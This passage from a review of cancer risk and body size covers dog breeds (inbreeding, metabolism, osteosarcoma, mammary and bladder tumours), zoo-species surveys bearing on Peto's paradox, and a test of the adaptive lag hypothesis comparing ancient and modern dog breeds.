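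Terriers as a group seem to have more cancer than other dogs of their size. All ten terrier breeds with figures from at least two sources were above the curve, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if each breed were equally likely to be above or below it. On average, their cancer share was 55% higher than predicted, or about 8 percentage points. Terriers share much of their ancestry, so a few gene variants from the founders of the group could have raised the risk in all ten breeds. The results are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be, but they still suggest a real difference from other dogs.

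In contrast, all eight pointer and setter breeds were below the curve, by 16% on average, but none had significantly less cancer than its size predicted. The group also did not have the lowest cancer share in every source.

### Inbreeding

Breeders often mate related dogs to keep a breed's appearance consistent. Harmful gene variants, including some that promote cancer, can then become common by chance. Large breeds tend to be more inbred than small ones, so inbreeding might explain some of the cancer that Nunney attributes to cell number.

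He tested this by comparing each breed's distance from the curve with several genetic measures of inbreeding. If inbreeding caused cancer, the most inbred breeds should have been above the curve. Four measures of inbreeding across the genome in three sources gave 12 correlations. None was statistically significant, and 11 of the 12 were slightly negative. A fifth measure, of diversity in a set of immune genes, showed no pattern either. The four breeds with the most excess cancer were only somewhat more inbred than average.

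Kraus found the opposite tendency, with slightly higher cancer shares in breeds with less genetic diversity, but it was not significant either. Inbreeding may still raise the risk of particular cancers in particular breeds, an effect that averages across dozens of breeds could easily miss.

Inbred breeds lived shorter lives than expected for their weight. Three of the measures of inbreeding were significantly linked to shorter life and explained 5.5 to 11% of the variation in lifespan that weight did not explain. After Kraus and her colleagues adjusted for size, the most genetically diverse breeds in the Finnish data lived about 1.7 years longer than the least diverse.

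The shorter lives of inbred breeds probably lower their cancer share, which could hide a modest increase in cancer at each age. The test therefore rules out inbreeding as a major cause of the differences in cancer share between breeds, but it doesn't rule out a small effect on cancer risk.

### Metabolic rate

Some biologists think that larger animals' slower metabolism protects them from cancer by limiting damage to DNA. Maciak and Michalak (2014), in *Cell size and cancer*, add that larger animals have larger cells, which divide more slowly. They calculate that if whale cells divided half as often as human cells, a whale's risk of colon cancer would fall within the range found in mice and people. If so, large species might need no additional cancer suppression.

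Dogs can help test the idea because metabolic rate per kilogram also falls with weight across breeds, roughly in proportion to weight to the power −0.16. A 35 kg dog therefore uses about 37% less energy per kilogram than a 2 kg dog. If its cells also acquired mutations 37% more slowly, and cancer required four driver mutations, the risk per cell would be 84% lower, because the reduction applies to each mutation. This would offset most of the effect of having more cells. After allowing for the larger breed's shorter life, its cancer share would be only about 14% higher than the 2 kg breed's, and the share would peak at a weight of about 14 kg.

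In the death records, cancer accounted for 10% or less of deaths in the smallest breeds, and the highest shares were mostly in breeds of around 35 kg. Nunney concludes that the records give no support to the metabolic explanation.

That conclusion depends on canine cancers needing about four driver mutations. If they needed only two, the same reduction in metabolism would leave the 35 kg breed with about 4.5 times the cancer share of the 2 kg breed, and the curve would peak at about 42 kg. Nunney did not fit such a curve, which would be much harder to rule out with such scattered records. The estimate from human tumours makes an average of two unlikely, but metabolism could also have a weaker effect than the calculation assumes.

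The Dog Aging Project survey is more compatible with a protective effect of metabolism. With four driver mutations, the full metabolic effect would make a 45 kg dog about 2.2 times as likely to develop cancer as a 5 kg dog of the same age, while cell number alone predicts a ninefold difference. The survey's figure of 2.8 is much closer to the first prediction, but it is weak evidence for the effect because missing cancer deaths probably lower the figure.

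Maciak and Michalak acknowledge that large dogs get more bone cancer despite their lower metabolic rates. They add that selective breeding has given dogs many other health problems, such as heart disease and hip dysplasia, so dogs are a doubtful guide to how size affects cancer in other animals.

Growth hormones might also mask some protection that large dogs get from slower metabolism. Nam and colleagues cite evidence that large breeds have more IGF-1 in their blood than small breeds, even as adults. If the extra IGF-1 makes their cells divide faster, it would raise their cancer risk while slower metabolism lowered it, and the records would show only the combined result. Dogs therefore provide better evidence than people that larger bodies get more cancer, but they are less useful for separating the effect of cell number from that of growth hormones. Comparing dogs of the same weight but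 different IGF-1 levels would separate the two effects more directly.

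## Bone cancer and other single cancers in dogs

Nunney's analysis of dog breeds combined deaths from all cancers. If large dogs get more cancer only because they have more cells, the risk of each type of cancer should also rise roughly in proportion to weight, at least in organs that grow in proportion to the body. The risk of osteosarcoma, the most common cancer that starts in bone, rises much more steeply than that, but mammary tumours may be more common in small breeds.

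### Osteosarcoma and weight

Osteosarcoma usually develops near the ends of the long bones of the legs. It is painful and spreads early. The disease is rare in people, but *Risk Factors for Development of Canine and Human Osteosarcoma* (Makielski, Mills and colleagues, 2019) estimates that it may be 10 to 50 times as common in dogs.

In a 1966 study that Nunney cites, R. A. Tjalma found that dogs over 35 kg had more than 150 times the risk of bone cancer, presumably compared with small dogs, though a 40 kg dog has only about eight times as many cells as a 5 kg dog. Some later estimates are far lower. Makielski and colleagues cite one study in which dogs over 45 kg had an odds ratio of 5.6 compared with dogs under 10 kg. For a disease this rare, an odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of risks. In another study they cite, the odds ratio was 22.8 for breeds over 45 kg and 15.8 for breeds taller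 than 61 cm. These two figures are hard to interpret because they give the comparison group as German shepherds, which are also large.

Two British studies are much larger. *Dog breeds and body conformations with predisposition to osteosarcoma in the UK* (Edmunds, Smalley and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,756 dogs whose biopsies showed osteosarcoma with 905,211 dogs without it. After adjustment for age, sex and neutering, dogs over 40 kg had 18 times the odds of osteosarcoma that dogs under 10 kg had. (The abstract gives 45 times, but the results table and text give 18.) *Dog breeds and conformations predisposed to osteosarcoma in the UK* (O'Neill, Edmunds and colleagues, 2023) searched the records of ordinary veterinary practices and found 331 cases among 905,552 dogs in 2016. It adjusted for age and insurance status.

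The table shows both sets of odds relative to dogs of 10 to 20 kg, along with the increase expected from cell number alone.

| Dog's weight | Predicted from cell number | O'Neill and colleagues | Edmunds and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 kg | about 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 10–20 kg | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20–30 kg | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 30–40 kg | 2.3 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 40–50 kg | 3.0 | 15 | 3.1 (all dogs over 40 kg) |
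| 50–60 kg | 3.7 | 43 | – |
| 60 kg or more | over 4 | 37 | – |

The studies agree about the smallest dogs but differ widely about large ones. The main reason is probably that the biopsy laboratory had no record of the dogs' weights, so Edmunds and colleagues gave each dog with osteosarcoma the average weight for its breed and sex. If they did this for crossbred dogs too, many large crossbreds would have ended up in a middle weight band. In their study, 26% of the cases with a weight were in the 10 to 20 kg band, compared with 10% in the later study by O'Neill and colleagues. O'Neill and colleagues took weights from the dogs' own records, so their results are probably a better guide to the effect of size, although they had fewer cases.

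In those results, the odds of the disease rise roughly between the square and the cube of weight. Dogs of 50 to 60 kg had almost 300 times the odds of dogs under 10 kg, which makes Tjalma's figure more believable. But only four dogs under 10 kg had the disease, so this ratio is very imprecise.

A 55 kg dog has 3.7 times as many cells as a 15 kg dog, which leaves a roughly 12-fold difference in risk that cell number doesn't explain. If osteosarcoma needs four driver mutations, as Nunney estimated for canine cancer in general, the larger dog's bone-forming cells would have to divide about 85% more often to produce that difference.

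Weight also matters within breeds. O'Neill and colleagues found that dogs at or above the average weight for their breed had 1.65 times the odds of osteosarcoma compared with lighter dogs. If the heavier group weighed 25% more, the difference in cell number would predict an odds ratio of only 1.25. Some earlier studies had found more osteosarcoma in males, but in this study the difference between the sexes disappeared after adjustment for weight relative to the breed average.

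### Tall teenagers

The risk of osteosarcoma in people also rises more steeply with size than cell number alone would explain. Makielski and colleagues cite odds ratios of 1.35 for teenagers who are taller than average for their age and 2.60 for those in the tallest tenth. If the comparison group was the shorter half of teenagers, the tallest tenth would be roughly 20 cm taller on average. Even if the number of bone cells rose with the cube of height, that difference would raise the risk by only about 40%, compared with the 160% increase in these studies. Babies with a high birth weight also have a higher risk later. The disease remains very rare among tall teenagers, and patients are only 2 to 3 cm taller on average than other people of their age.

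Tall teenagers get osteosarcoma considerably more often than short ones, even though the two groups mostly share a gene pool. This makes it less likely that large dogs get more osteosarcoma only because of genes specific to their breeds.

### Bone growth, load and neutering

Bones lengthen at growth plates, layers of dividing cells near their ends, and most osteosarcomas develop at or near these plates. Makielski and colleagues argue that long bones need more cell divisions to form and later to renew themselves. Adult bone probably renews itself much more slowly than the lining of the colon, so growth accounts for a larger share of its cell divisions.

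The age at which people get osteosarcoma supports this explanation. Cases peak at 10 to 14 in girls and 15 to 19 in boys, which roughly matches their growth spurts. In one study, boys with the disease had started their growth spurt and reached their full height earlier than boys with other bone conditions. Dogs fit less well, because 80% of their cases occur after age 7, long after growth has ended, and only 6 to 8% occur before age 3. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that growth could cause an early change in bone cells, which then need further mutations to become cancerous. This would fit the multistage model, but the biology of growth plates in this disease is poorly understood.

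Short-legged dogs might show whether long bones matter apart from weight. In O'Neill's study, breeds with a gene variant for very short legs, such as dachshunds, had a tenth of the odds of bone cancer that other breeds had. But most of these breeds are also small, and the comparison did not adjust for weight. Cairn and Scottish terriers are small too, but the variant seems to be less common in them, and Edmunds and colleagues found that their odds were similar to those of crossbreds. This suggests that short legs protect dogs somewhat more than small size alone does, but the two terrier breeds had only 11 cases between them.

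Large bodies also put more load on the legs, which could cause tiny fractures and make bone cells divide to repair them. A dog's front legs carry about 60% of its weight and develop more osteosarcomas than its back legs. In teenagers, 75% of cases occur in the legs and 11% in the arms, although leg bones are also longer. The Belgian study *Gonadectomy and Its Association with Orthopedic and Neoplastic Disorders* found no link between osteosarcoma and body condition in female dogs, which counts against load as a major cause because being overweight adds to the load on their bones.

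Early neutering might contribute by prolonging growth, because sex hormones help close the growth plates. In the Belgian study, females spayed early had 2.5 times the odds of unspayed females, while those spayed late had no significant increase. Edmunds and colleagues found that neutered dogs had about eight times the odds of unneutered ones, but they warn that owners who can afford a biopsy may also be more likely to neuter their dogs. In O'Neill's study, which did not require a biopsy, neutering had no significant effect after adjustment for other factors.

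Neutering could explain only a small part of the size effect. Even if owners spayed every large dog early and never spayed a small one, the Belgian result would account for only a 2.5-fold difference between the two groups.

### Inherited risk of osteosarcoma

Breeds of similar weight can have very different risks of osteosarcoma. O'Neill and colleagues found that greyhounds had 12 times the odds of crossbreds, while Labradors and German shepherds had only about 1.5 times. In the earlier British study, mastiffs had nine times the odds of crossbreds, but the similarly heavy Dogue de Bordeaux had only about twice the odds. The Scottish deerhound had 118 times the odds in O'Neill's study, although this figure comes from only four cases. According to Nunney, osteosarcoma causes 15 to 20% of deerhound deaths, and much of the risk is inherited.

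Breeders may have spread genetic variants that promote osteosarcoma by choosing large dogs. Some of these variants might also increase size, while others might lie close to a size gene and be inherited with it. Nunney notes that five of the breeds with the highest risk (the Great Dane, Saint Bernard, Irish wolfhound, greyhound and Rottweiler) belong to four separate branches of the dog family tree. Variants from one shared ancestor are therefore unlikely to explain why so many large breeds get the disease.

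A genetic study of greyhounds, Rottweilers and Irish wolfhounds linked osteosarcoma to 33 places in the genome, none of them shared between the breeds. Makielski and colleagues point out that the lack of overlap is partly due to a limit of the method, because comparing Rottweilers with and without cancer cannot reveal a risk variant if every Rottweiler carries it.

### The IGF-1 gene and dog size

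Some of the size difference between breeds comes from variation in the gene for IGF-1. Edmunds and colleagues report that genetic studies have also found variants at this gene that are more common in dogs with osteosarcoma. This is weak evidence that the size variant directly promotes cancer. As with human height variants, it could be linked to cancer only because it makes bodies bigger, or a neighbouring variant could be responsible.

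The studies included only the same three large breeds, in which few dogs are likely to carry the small-size version of IGF-1. Makielski's and O'Neill's groups emphasise a different part of the genome, CDKN2A/B, which contains genes that restrain cell division. The IGF-1 variant helps explain why dogs differ in size, but its effect on cancer apart from size therefore remains uncertain.

### Mammary tumours in small breeds

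Mammary tumours seem to contradict the cell-number hypothesis. Nunney cites records from the Swiss canine cancer registry in which these tumours were more common in small breeds than in large ones. He does not say whether the comparison was adjusted for age or spaying, either of which might distort it.

One possible reason is that small dogs live longer, which gives mammary tumours more time to develop. Nunney's formula predicts a lifespan of 12.9 years for a 5 kg breed and 10.5 years for a 35 kg breed. If a tumour needs four driver mutations, the longer life would multiply the small breed's risk by about 2.3. But the large breed has seven times as many cells, so the small breed should still have only about a third of the large breed's lifetime risk. Longer life alone could cancel out the difference in cell number only if mammary tumours needed more than nine driver mutations, which is implausible.

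Spaying could explain the rest of the difference if owners of small dogs spay them less often or later. Spaying removes the ovaries, whose hormones stimulate mammary tissue. *The Golden Retriever Lifetime Study* (Guy, Page and colleagues, 2015) lists exposure to these hormones as a risk factor for mammary cancer, but it also cites a systematic review that found the evidence too weak to establish a direct link. Even if spaying prevented every mammary tumour, the proportion of unspayed females would have to be three times as high in the small breed just to make the two risks equal. Age and spaying together could therefore explain the Swiss result only if spaying differed greatly between small and large dogs.

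Cell number probably affects cancer risk in mammary tissue too, since taller women get more breast cancer. Inherited risk in a few popular small breeds could also explain the Swiss records.

### How a few founders can outweigh size

Scottish terriers weigh only about 10 kg, but Nunney cites evidence that they are about 20 times as likely to get bladder cancer as mixed-breed dogs. Cell number cannot explain this, because the average mixed-breed dog is probably heavier.

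A likely reason is that each breed descends from a limited number of dogs. Suppose one dog in 1,000 carries a variant that promotes bladder cancer. If one of a breed's ten founders carries it, carriers are 100 times as common in the new breed as among other dogs. The variant can then spread further by chance, or because breeders use a male carrier to father many litters.

Nobody has shown that this happened in Scottish terriers. The breed is not especially inbred, but a single harmful variant can become common without much loss of diversity elsewhere in the genome. Environment also seems to affect which Scottish terriers get bladder cancer. Guy and colleagues cite studies in which eating vegetables reduced the risk and exposure to herbicides raised it.

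The flat-coated retriever is the only breed with significantly more cancer overall than its size predicts. Labradors and golden retrievers weigh about as much, so the excess must come from something other than size, most probably inherited variants. Flat-coated retrievers often get histiocytic sarcoma, a cancer of certain immune cells, and Bernese mountain dogs are also prone to it.

### Which part of the size effect is general

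Osteosarcoma is too rare to explain why large dogs get more cancer overall. In O'Neill's records, 48 of about 19,900 dogs weighing 40 to 50 kg had the disease during 2016, or 0.24%. That is a risk of roughly 2.4% over a life of about ten years, whereas cancer causes about 31% of deaths at that weight on Nunney's curve. Even if vets missed half of the osteosarcomas, other cancers would account for most of the cancer deaths. Osteosarcoma matters more in dogs of 50 to 60 kg, whose lifetime risk of the disease is about 5%.

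Overall cancer risk rises roughly in proportion to body size, which looks like a general effect of size. Osteosarcoma risk rises much more steeply. This probably comes from the way bones grow, since the same pattern appears in tall teenagers and in several unrelated breeds. Breeding has further raised the risk of osteosarcoma in some large breeds, such as the deerhound, and has separately raised the risk of bladder cancer or histiocytic sarcoma in certain breeds.

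Comparing large and small dogs within one breed could separate the effect of size from most of these breed differences. The Golden Retriever Lifetime Study set out to follow 3,000 dogs from before the age of two, with a veterinary examination every year. With 500 tumours, it should be able to detect a hazard ratio of 1.3. If the larger half of the dogs weighed 25% more than the smaller half, the expected ratio based on cell number would be about 1.25, so even this study might narrowly miss the effect.

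## Do larger species have more cancer?

Biologists would have little reason to think that large species evolved stronger cancer suppression if cancer rose as steeply from small species to large ones as it does from small dogs to large dogs. Early surveys of zoo animals found no rise with size. In 2025, however, two analyses found that larger species have somewhat more cancer, and one rejected Peto's paradox altogether.

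### Surveys of zoo animals

Most data on cancer in other species come from zoos, where vets routinely perform necropsies (animal post-mortems) to find the cause of death. In *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants*, Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues (2015) used 14 years of necropsies from San Diego Zoo and an online database of elephant deaths. The 36 mammal species they compared ranged from a 51 g mouse to the 4,800 kg elephant, and the share of deaths due to cancer did not rise with weight or lifespan.

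In *Cancer risk across mammals*, a much larger survey, Vincze and colleagues used the records of 110,148 adult zoo mammals from 191 species, including 11,840 with necropsy results. They counted a cancer only if the pathologist thought it had contributed to the animal's death. Each doubling of a species' weight went with a 2.8% lower risk of dying of cancer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Weight explained less than 1% of the variation in risk between species. Diet seemed to matter more, since species that often eat other mammals had a higher risk than those that rarely or never do.

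Other researchers count every tumour found at necropsy, whether or not it killed the animal. In *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), Compton and colleagues analysed 16,049 necropsies of 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. Larger species had more tumours when the count included benign ones, which do not invade other tissues. For malignant tumours alone (those that count as cancer), the rise appeared only after the researchers adjusted for gestation time. A 2023 preprint of the same title, by Compton, Harris and colleagues, gives the size of the effect without that adjustment. For every tenfold increase in weight, the proportion of animals with any tumour rose by 2.1 percentage points. The proportion with a malignant tumour rose by 0.65 points, which could easily be chance.

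Adjusting for gestation makes the result harder to interpret. Large species tend to have long pregnancies, and species with long pregnancies had fewer malignant tumours. Compton and colleagues suggest that species with unusually long pregnancies for their size devote more resources to controlling how their cells divide. If so, the adjustment removes the effect of some of the cancer suppression that large species evolved, so the adjusted figure overstates how much more cancer they have.

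In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 263 species from Compton's survey with a different statistical method. Without adjusting for gestation, they found that malignant tumours were significantly more common in larger species, both among birds and mammals and among amphibians and reptiles. Because they used the same necropsies, their result is not an independent confirmation.

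### Why the surveys disagree

Many tumours never kill the animal, so surveys of tumours and surveys of deaths can give different answers. *Paradoxical indeed*, a reply to Butler's paper by Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), cites studies in which about 41% of Asian elephants had a tumour, but only 0.4 to 14.6% had a malignant one. Abegglen and colleagues estimated that cancer caused 4.8% of elephant deaths, and about a third of that figure is an allowance for deaths with no clear recorded cause. Elephants can therefore look either prone to tumours or unusually resistant to cancer, depending on the measure.

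Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, applied one statistical method to both kinds of data. Among mammals, malignant tumours in Compton's data were slightly more common in heavier species, while cancer deaths in Vincze's data were slightly less common. Different statistical methods therefore don't fully explain the disagreement. It may also arise because tumours have to grow larger to kill a large animal, or because zoos take better care of their large animals.

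Small samples also make the results less certain. Abegglen and colleagues required only 10 necropsies per species, and the later surveys required 20. In *Lifetime cancer prevalence and life history traits in mammals*, another survey from San Diego, none of the 13 moose had cancer. But if cancer affected 10% of moose, a sample of 13 would contain no cases about a quarter of the time.

Dujon and colleagues tested how much sample size matters by shuffling the sample sizes among species while keeping each species' cancer rate the same. Malignant tumours still rose significantly with weight in 42 of 50 trials for mammals, but in only 8 of 50 for Compton's bird data. Dujon and colleagues conclude that the available data are not yet enough to settle whether cancer rises with size.

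Zoo animals may also live longer than wild ones and reach ages at which natural selection has done little to prevent cancer. Butler and colleagues note that captivity usually extends life most in short-lived species. Since these species are mostly small, zoo life could raise their cancer rates and hide part of any increase in cancer with body size. But there is little evidence that this effect is large. In the preprint, Compton and colleagues found that most animals with tumours had died before reaching the average lifespan of their species. Among 61 species of birds and mammals, Butler and colleagues found no significant link between typical age at death and malignant tumours. This is surprising because cancer rises steeply with age within a species. Either long-lived species are better protected or the data are too noisy to show the link.

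The last difficulty is shared ancestry. If four related species have little cancer because their common ancestor evolved strong suppression, they count as one piece of evidence, not four, as Lynch explains. Abegglen treated every species as independent. The usual correction for ancestry assumes that cancer rates follow a bell curve, but many species have a rate of zero. Butler and colleagues avoided this problem by modelling the number of malignant tumours in each species instead of the rate. Correcting for ancestry leaves fewer independent comparisons than there are species, but still many, because large bodies evolved separately in 10 of the 11 orders of placental mammals, according to Tollis and colleagues.

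### How small the rise is

In Butler's analysis, malignant tumours in birds and mammals rise with weight to the power 0.126. A species 1,000 times heavier than another should therefore have about 2.4 times as much cancer, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 4.6 times. For amphibians and reptiles, the analysis used body length and gave a power of 0.403. If weight rises with the cube of length, this equals a power of about 0.13 for weight, almost the same as in birds and mammals.

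If cancer risk rose in proportion to cell number, the power would be 1. Suppose 3% of the animals in a 1 kg species develop cancer, which is close to the median of 3.2% across species in AACR's *Bigger, Heavier Animals May Get More Cancer Than Others*, a summary of Compton's survey. In a 1,000 kg species with the same risk per cell, the average animal would develop about 30 separate cancers, so practically every animal would get cancer. Butler's estimate implies that about 7% would. *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology* similarly predicts that 96% of elephants would develop cancer if they were no better protected than people.

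Cancer rises much more steeply with size within a species than across species. The table shows the increase in cancer associated with 10% more cells, with cell number estimated from lean mass in people and from body weight in other animals.

| Comparison | Additional cancer with 10% more cells |
|---|---|
| Risk proportional to cell number | 10% |
| Taller women, in the cohorts Nunney pooled | 9% |
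| Taller men, in the same cohorts | 8% |
| Heavier dogs, in the Dog Aging Project | 5% |
| Heavier species of birds and mammals, malignant tumours (Butler and colleagues) | 1% |
| Heavier species of mammals, cancer deaths (Vincze and colleagues) | −0.4% (not significant) |

The figures for people and dogs compare individuals of the same age, whereas the figures for species compare whole lifetimes. Large species usually live longer, so comparing species at equal ages would make the contrast greater. The figure for dogs is also probably too low, because it comes from a survey of living animals only.

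The 2025 dispute is largely about what Peto's paradox means. Butler and colleagues took it to mean that cancer has no relation to size across species, so any increase in cancer with size would disprove it. In their reply, Compton and colleagues argue that Peto's puzzle was about how much more cancer large animals should have. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, makes the same point using Butler's results, in which the proportion of animals with cancer rises from about 2.5% to 7% over a roughly 3,000-fold range of weight.

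Lynch concludes that the paradox is false in the strict sense but true in the looser sense that large species have less cancer than their size predicts. The contrast with people and dogs depends only on the looser sense, and Butler and colleagues accept that sense. They too think that larger birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth.

### Whether suppression explains the weak rise

A weak rise is compatible with stronger suppression in larger species. Because suppression is costly, there is no reason to expect it to cancel the effect of size exactly. The change required is also modest. Abegglen and colleagues calculated that a 2.17-fold lower mutation rate would protect elephants as well as people, despite their having 100 times as many cells. By the same reasoning, if a cancer needs six driver mutations, a mutation rate about 2.7 times lower would turn a 1,000-fold difference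 in risk into the 2.4-fold difference that Butler and colleagues found. (Both figures ignore differences in lifespan.)

Direct evidence for this explanation is limited. In the preprint, Compton and colleagues had mutation rates for only nine of their species. Tumours were more common in species whose cells collected mutations faster, but the link was not quite significant for malignant tumours. The researchers also damaged the DNA of cells from 15 species and found no significant relation between how the cells responded and the species' cancer rate.

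The expected cancer rate is also uncertain. *Can Peto's paradox be used as the null hypothesis* points out that this rate is based on the assumption that every cell has the same chance of turning cancerous. Slower metabolism, for example, might lower that chance in large animals. The surveys therefore support a lower risk per cell in large species, but they cannot show what causes it.

### Species whose ancestors changed size quickly

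Butler and colleagues also tested whether a history of rapid change in size affects a species' cancer rate. They used evolutionary trees in which a branch is longer if body size changed faster along it, and added up the lengths of the branches leading to each living species. Among birds and mammals of the same weight, a species with twice the total had about 43% fewer malignant tumours (95% interval 14 to 64%). They estimate that past size change lowers the expected cancer rate by 56% in the Asian elephant but only 12% in the long-haired fruit bat, which is over 30,000 times lighter. They found no significant effect in amphibians and reptiles.

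The researchers think birds and mammals evolved stronger cancer suppression as their size changed. The species whose size changed most have less cancer for their weight, while we would expect them to have more if suppression had usually failed to keep pace with growth.

Compton and colleagues object that this measure counts evolutionary decreases in body size as well as increases. A small species with large ancestors would have a high total, and it might get little cancer because it inherited their defences. Such species could make rapid size change look protective even if rapid size increase was not. They also argue that when a species evolves a larger body quickly, its cancer defences could take time to catch up, a delay known as adaptive lag.

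Butler's measure can't rule out such a delay, because it totals the change over a species' whole history since the common ancestor of living mammals. That span is the same for every species, so a high total means faster change on average, but it doesn't show when the change happened. If the elephant's ancestors did most of their growing tens of millions of years ago, suppression has had plenty of time to catch up. The results are some evidence that suppression can keep pace with size over millions of years, but they don't show how quickly it evolves. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare species that grew recently with species that grew by the same amount long ago.

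## Did cancer suppression have too little time to evolve?

Breeders have produced dogs much larger than wolves within a few centuries, so dogs can show how cancer risk changes soon after body size increases. Caulin and Maley (2011), in *Peto's paradox: evolution's prescription for cancer prevention*, suggest that large dogs have probably not had enough time to evolve additional defences. Nunney (2012) noted that a dog that dies of cancer young leaves no puppies, which could favour stronger suppression, but he also thought that natural selection had had too little time to offset the effect of larger size.

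This idea is now called the adaptive lag hypothesis. It implies that the high cancer risk of large breeds is temporary. If breeders kept a breed at the same size for long enough, its cancer suppression should strengthen until cancer in young dogs was rare again.

The same delay should follow a decrease in size. Nunney puts the ancestral weight of dogs at about 35 kg and expects a 5 kg breed to have more suppression than it needs, because it has not had time to lose any. Birds may be a much older example, since they descend from larger dinosaurs. In the model in *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences*, birds lose some of their ancestors' defences if these otherwise reduce fitness and the necessary mutations arise often enough. If such mutations are rare, birds may still have excessive defences, which could explain why they get little cancer.

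Neither Caulin and Maley nor Nunney applies the hypothesis to human height. Caulin and Maley mention tall people alongside large dogs, but their explanation is that larger-than-average individuals have no more cancer defences than smaller members of their species. However, Europeans became about 10 cm taller during the 20th century, so human cancer suppression may also have lagged behind body size.

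### Shared genes and weak selection

Larger individuals could get more cancer even if cancer suppression had plenty of time to evolve. If tall and short people have equally strong suppression because they share a gene pool, as the height prediction assumes, tall people will get more cancer however long ago the population reached its present height.

Selection may also be too weak to strengthen suppression, because most human cancers occur after people have had their children, and breeders select dogs while the dogs are young. Nunney used this argument in his 2024 study of dog breeds and added that breeders do not usually aim to reduce cancer. He found no breed with significantly less cancer than expected for its size, which suggests that suppression has changed little in any of them.

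The three explanations make different predictions:

| Comparison | Too little time | Shared gene pool | Weak selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new large breeds | Less cancer in old breeds | No difference if the breeds still interbreed | Little difference, at least in late cancers |
| Early and late cancers | Early cancers become rarer first as a breed ages | Size raises the risk of both | Size raises mainly the risk of late cancers |
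| A population that becomes larger | More cancer for a time | No prediction | More late cancer, permanently |
| Large and small members of one population | No prediction | More cancer in large members, permanently | No prediction |

A shared gene pool explains differences in cancer risk within a population, while a lack of time and weak selection explain differences between populations. Lack of time and weak selection are hard to separate because weaker selection takes longer to have the same effect.

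### How many generations breeders have had

*A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* (da Silva, 2026) reports that breeders established most European dog breeds within the last 200 years, but that some other breeds are more than 500 years old. Dogs mostly breed between the ages of 2 and 6. If a generation is therefore about four years, those European breeds have had about 50 generations and the older breeds at least 125.

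Wild animals had far longer than dog breeds to evolve cancer suppression as they grew larger. Elephants reached their present size over tens of millions of years, and even 10 million years would be 400,000 25-year generations. If their ancestors were once as small as a rock hyrax, their weight has doubled about ten times, or once every 40,000 generations on average. Breeders who turned 35 kg dogs into 70 kg dogs within 200 years doubled their weight in 50 generations.

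Whether 50 generations is too few depends on the strength of selection. Suppose 1% of the copies of a gene in a breed are a variant that strengthens cancer suppression, and each copy of the variant gives a dog 8% more puppies, which is da Silva's estimate of the possible benefit in giant breeds. The variant would make up half of the copies after about 60 generations, or 240 years. This would take about 930 years if the advantage were 2%, and about 3,700 years if it were 0.5%. Old breeds would therefore have had enough time to adapt with an 8% advantage, though new ones would not, and with a 2% advantage even a 500-year-old breed would have had far too little time.

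This calculation assumes that the variant is already present and does not disappear by chance. Da Silva assumes an effective population size of 100 for a breed, meaning that the breed loses genetic variety as fast as an ideal population of 100 breeding dogs. In such a population, a variant at 1% exists in two copies. Even with an 8% advantage, it would disappear by chance about three times in four. If none of a breed's founders carried a useful variant, one would have to arise by mutation.

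The change required is small. If a cancer needs four driver mutations, a 16% lower mutation rate would cancel out the added risk from having twice as many cells. But Nunney expects suppression to increase in steps, such as the gain of another tumour suppressor gene, rather than through many variants of small effect. If he is right, a breed might go a very long time without the right mutation, then improve quickly once it arose.

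### Earlier work on dog lifespans

Da Silva's test grew out of *Dog life spans and the evolution of aging* (da Silva and Cross, 2023), which confirmed that larger breeds live shorter lives, after allowing for how closely the breeds are related. Differences in deaths from outside causes did not explain the pattern. Larger breeds had a higher risk of death from early adulthood onwards, mainly because of cancer.

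The disposable soma theory holds that animals divide limited resources between reproduction and the upkeep of their bodies, which includes suppressing cancer. One proposed explanation for the higher cancer risk of larger dogs is that breeders increased the size of dogs so quickly that this division had no time to adjust.

In the University of Adelaide's *Why don't larger dogs live as long as smaller breeds?* (2023), da Silva says that larger dogs do not necessarily age faster. However, in Mackenzie's *Why do big dogs die young?* (2024), Silvan Urfer, a vet with the Dog Aging Project, says that large dogs accumulate more cell damage because they grow so much. They also develop cataracts earlier. Variation in the IGF-1 gene accounts for about 15% of the variation in dog size, and Urfer suspects that high IGF-1 speeds up ageing. If large dogs do age faster, their short lives do not show that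 they lack cancer suppression.

### Comparing ancient and modern breeds

Da Silva reasoned that if suppression takes time to evolve, old breeds should have less cancer and longer lives than new breeds of the same size. They should also have smaller litters, because stronger suppression would reduce fertility. Experiments on mice support the idea that suppression has such drawbacks. Mice engineered to make more of the protein from the tumour suppressor gene TP53 got less cancer, but they grew more slowly, were less fertile and died younger.

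He used DNA to classify breeds as ancient if less than 20% of their ancestry was modern European, and as modern if at least 90% was. This gave seven ancient breeds and 104 modern ones, but judging from the statistics he reports, only about 61 of the modern breeds had the data he needed. He took lifespans and causes of death mainly from the Finnish Kennel Club database that Nunney also used, and litter sizes from Norwegian kennel club records. For four ancient breeds he had to use other sources, which often gave only a range of values, in which case he used the midpoint.

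He compared the two groups using regression that accounts for shared ancestry. Ancient breeds lived 1.29 years longer than modern breeds of the same weight, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.9 years. They also had smaller litters, with an expected 4.3 puppies at 10 kg, compared with 5.1 for modern breeds, and 6.9 at 50 kg, compared with 7.9. The differences in lifespan and litter size were both statistically significant.

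Data on cancer deaths were available for only three ancient breeds: the basenji, the chow chow and the Tibetan mastiff. In modern breeds, the share of deaths caused by cancer rose from 17% at 10 kg to 29% at 50 kg. In the three ancient breeds, the fitted share fell by about two-thirds over the same weight range. The difference between the slopes was significant (p = 0.001), but da Silva says that three breeds are too few for a firm conclusion about cancer.

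### What the comparison can show

The result for cancer depends heavily on the Tibetan mastiff, the only one of the three breeds heavier than a wolf. With only three points, one heavy breed with little cancer is enough to make the line slope downwards. Nunney also noticed the mastiff's low cancer share, but the figure comes from 72 dogs in one database, and no other source has confirmed it. Breeds of the same size, such as flat-coated retrievers and Labradors, can also differ greatly in cancer for reasons unrelated to the breeds' age.

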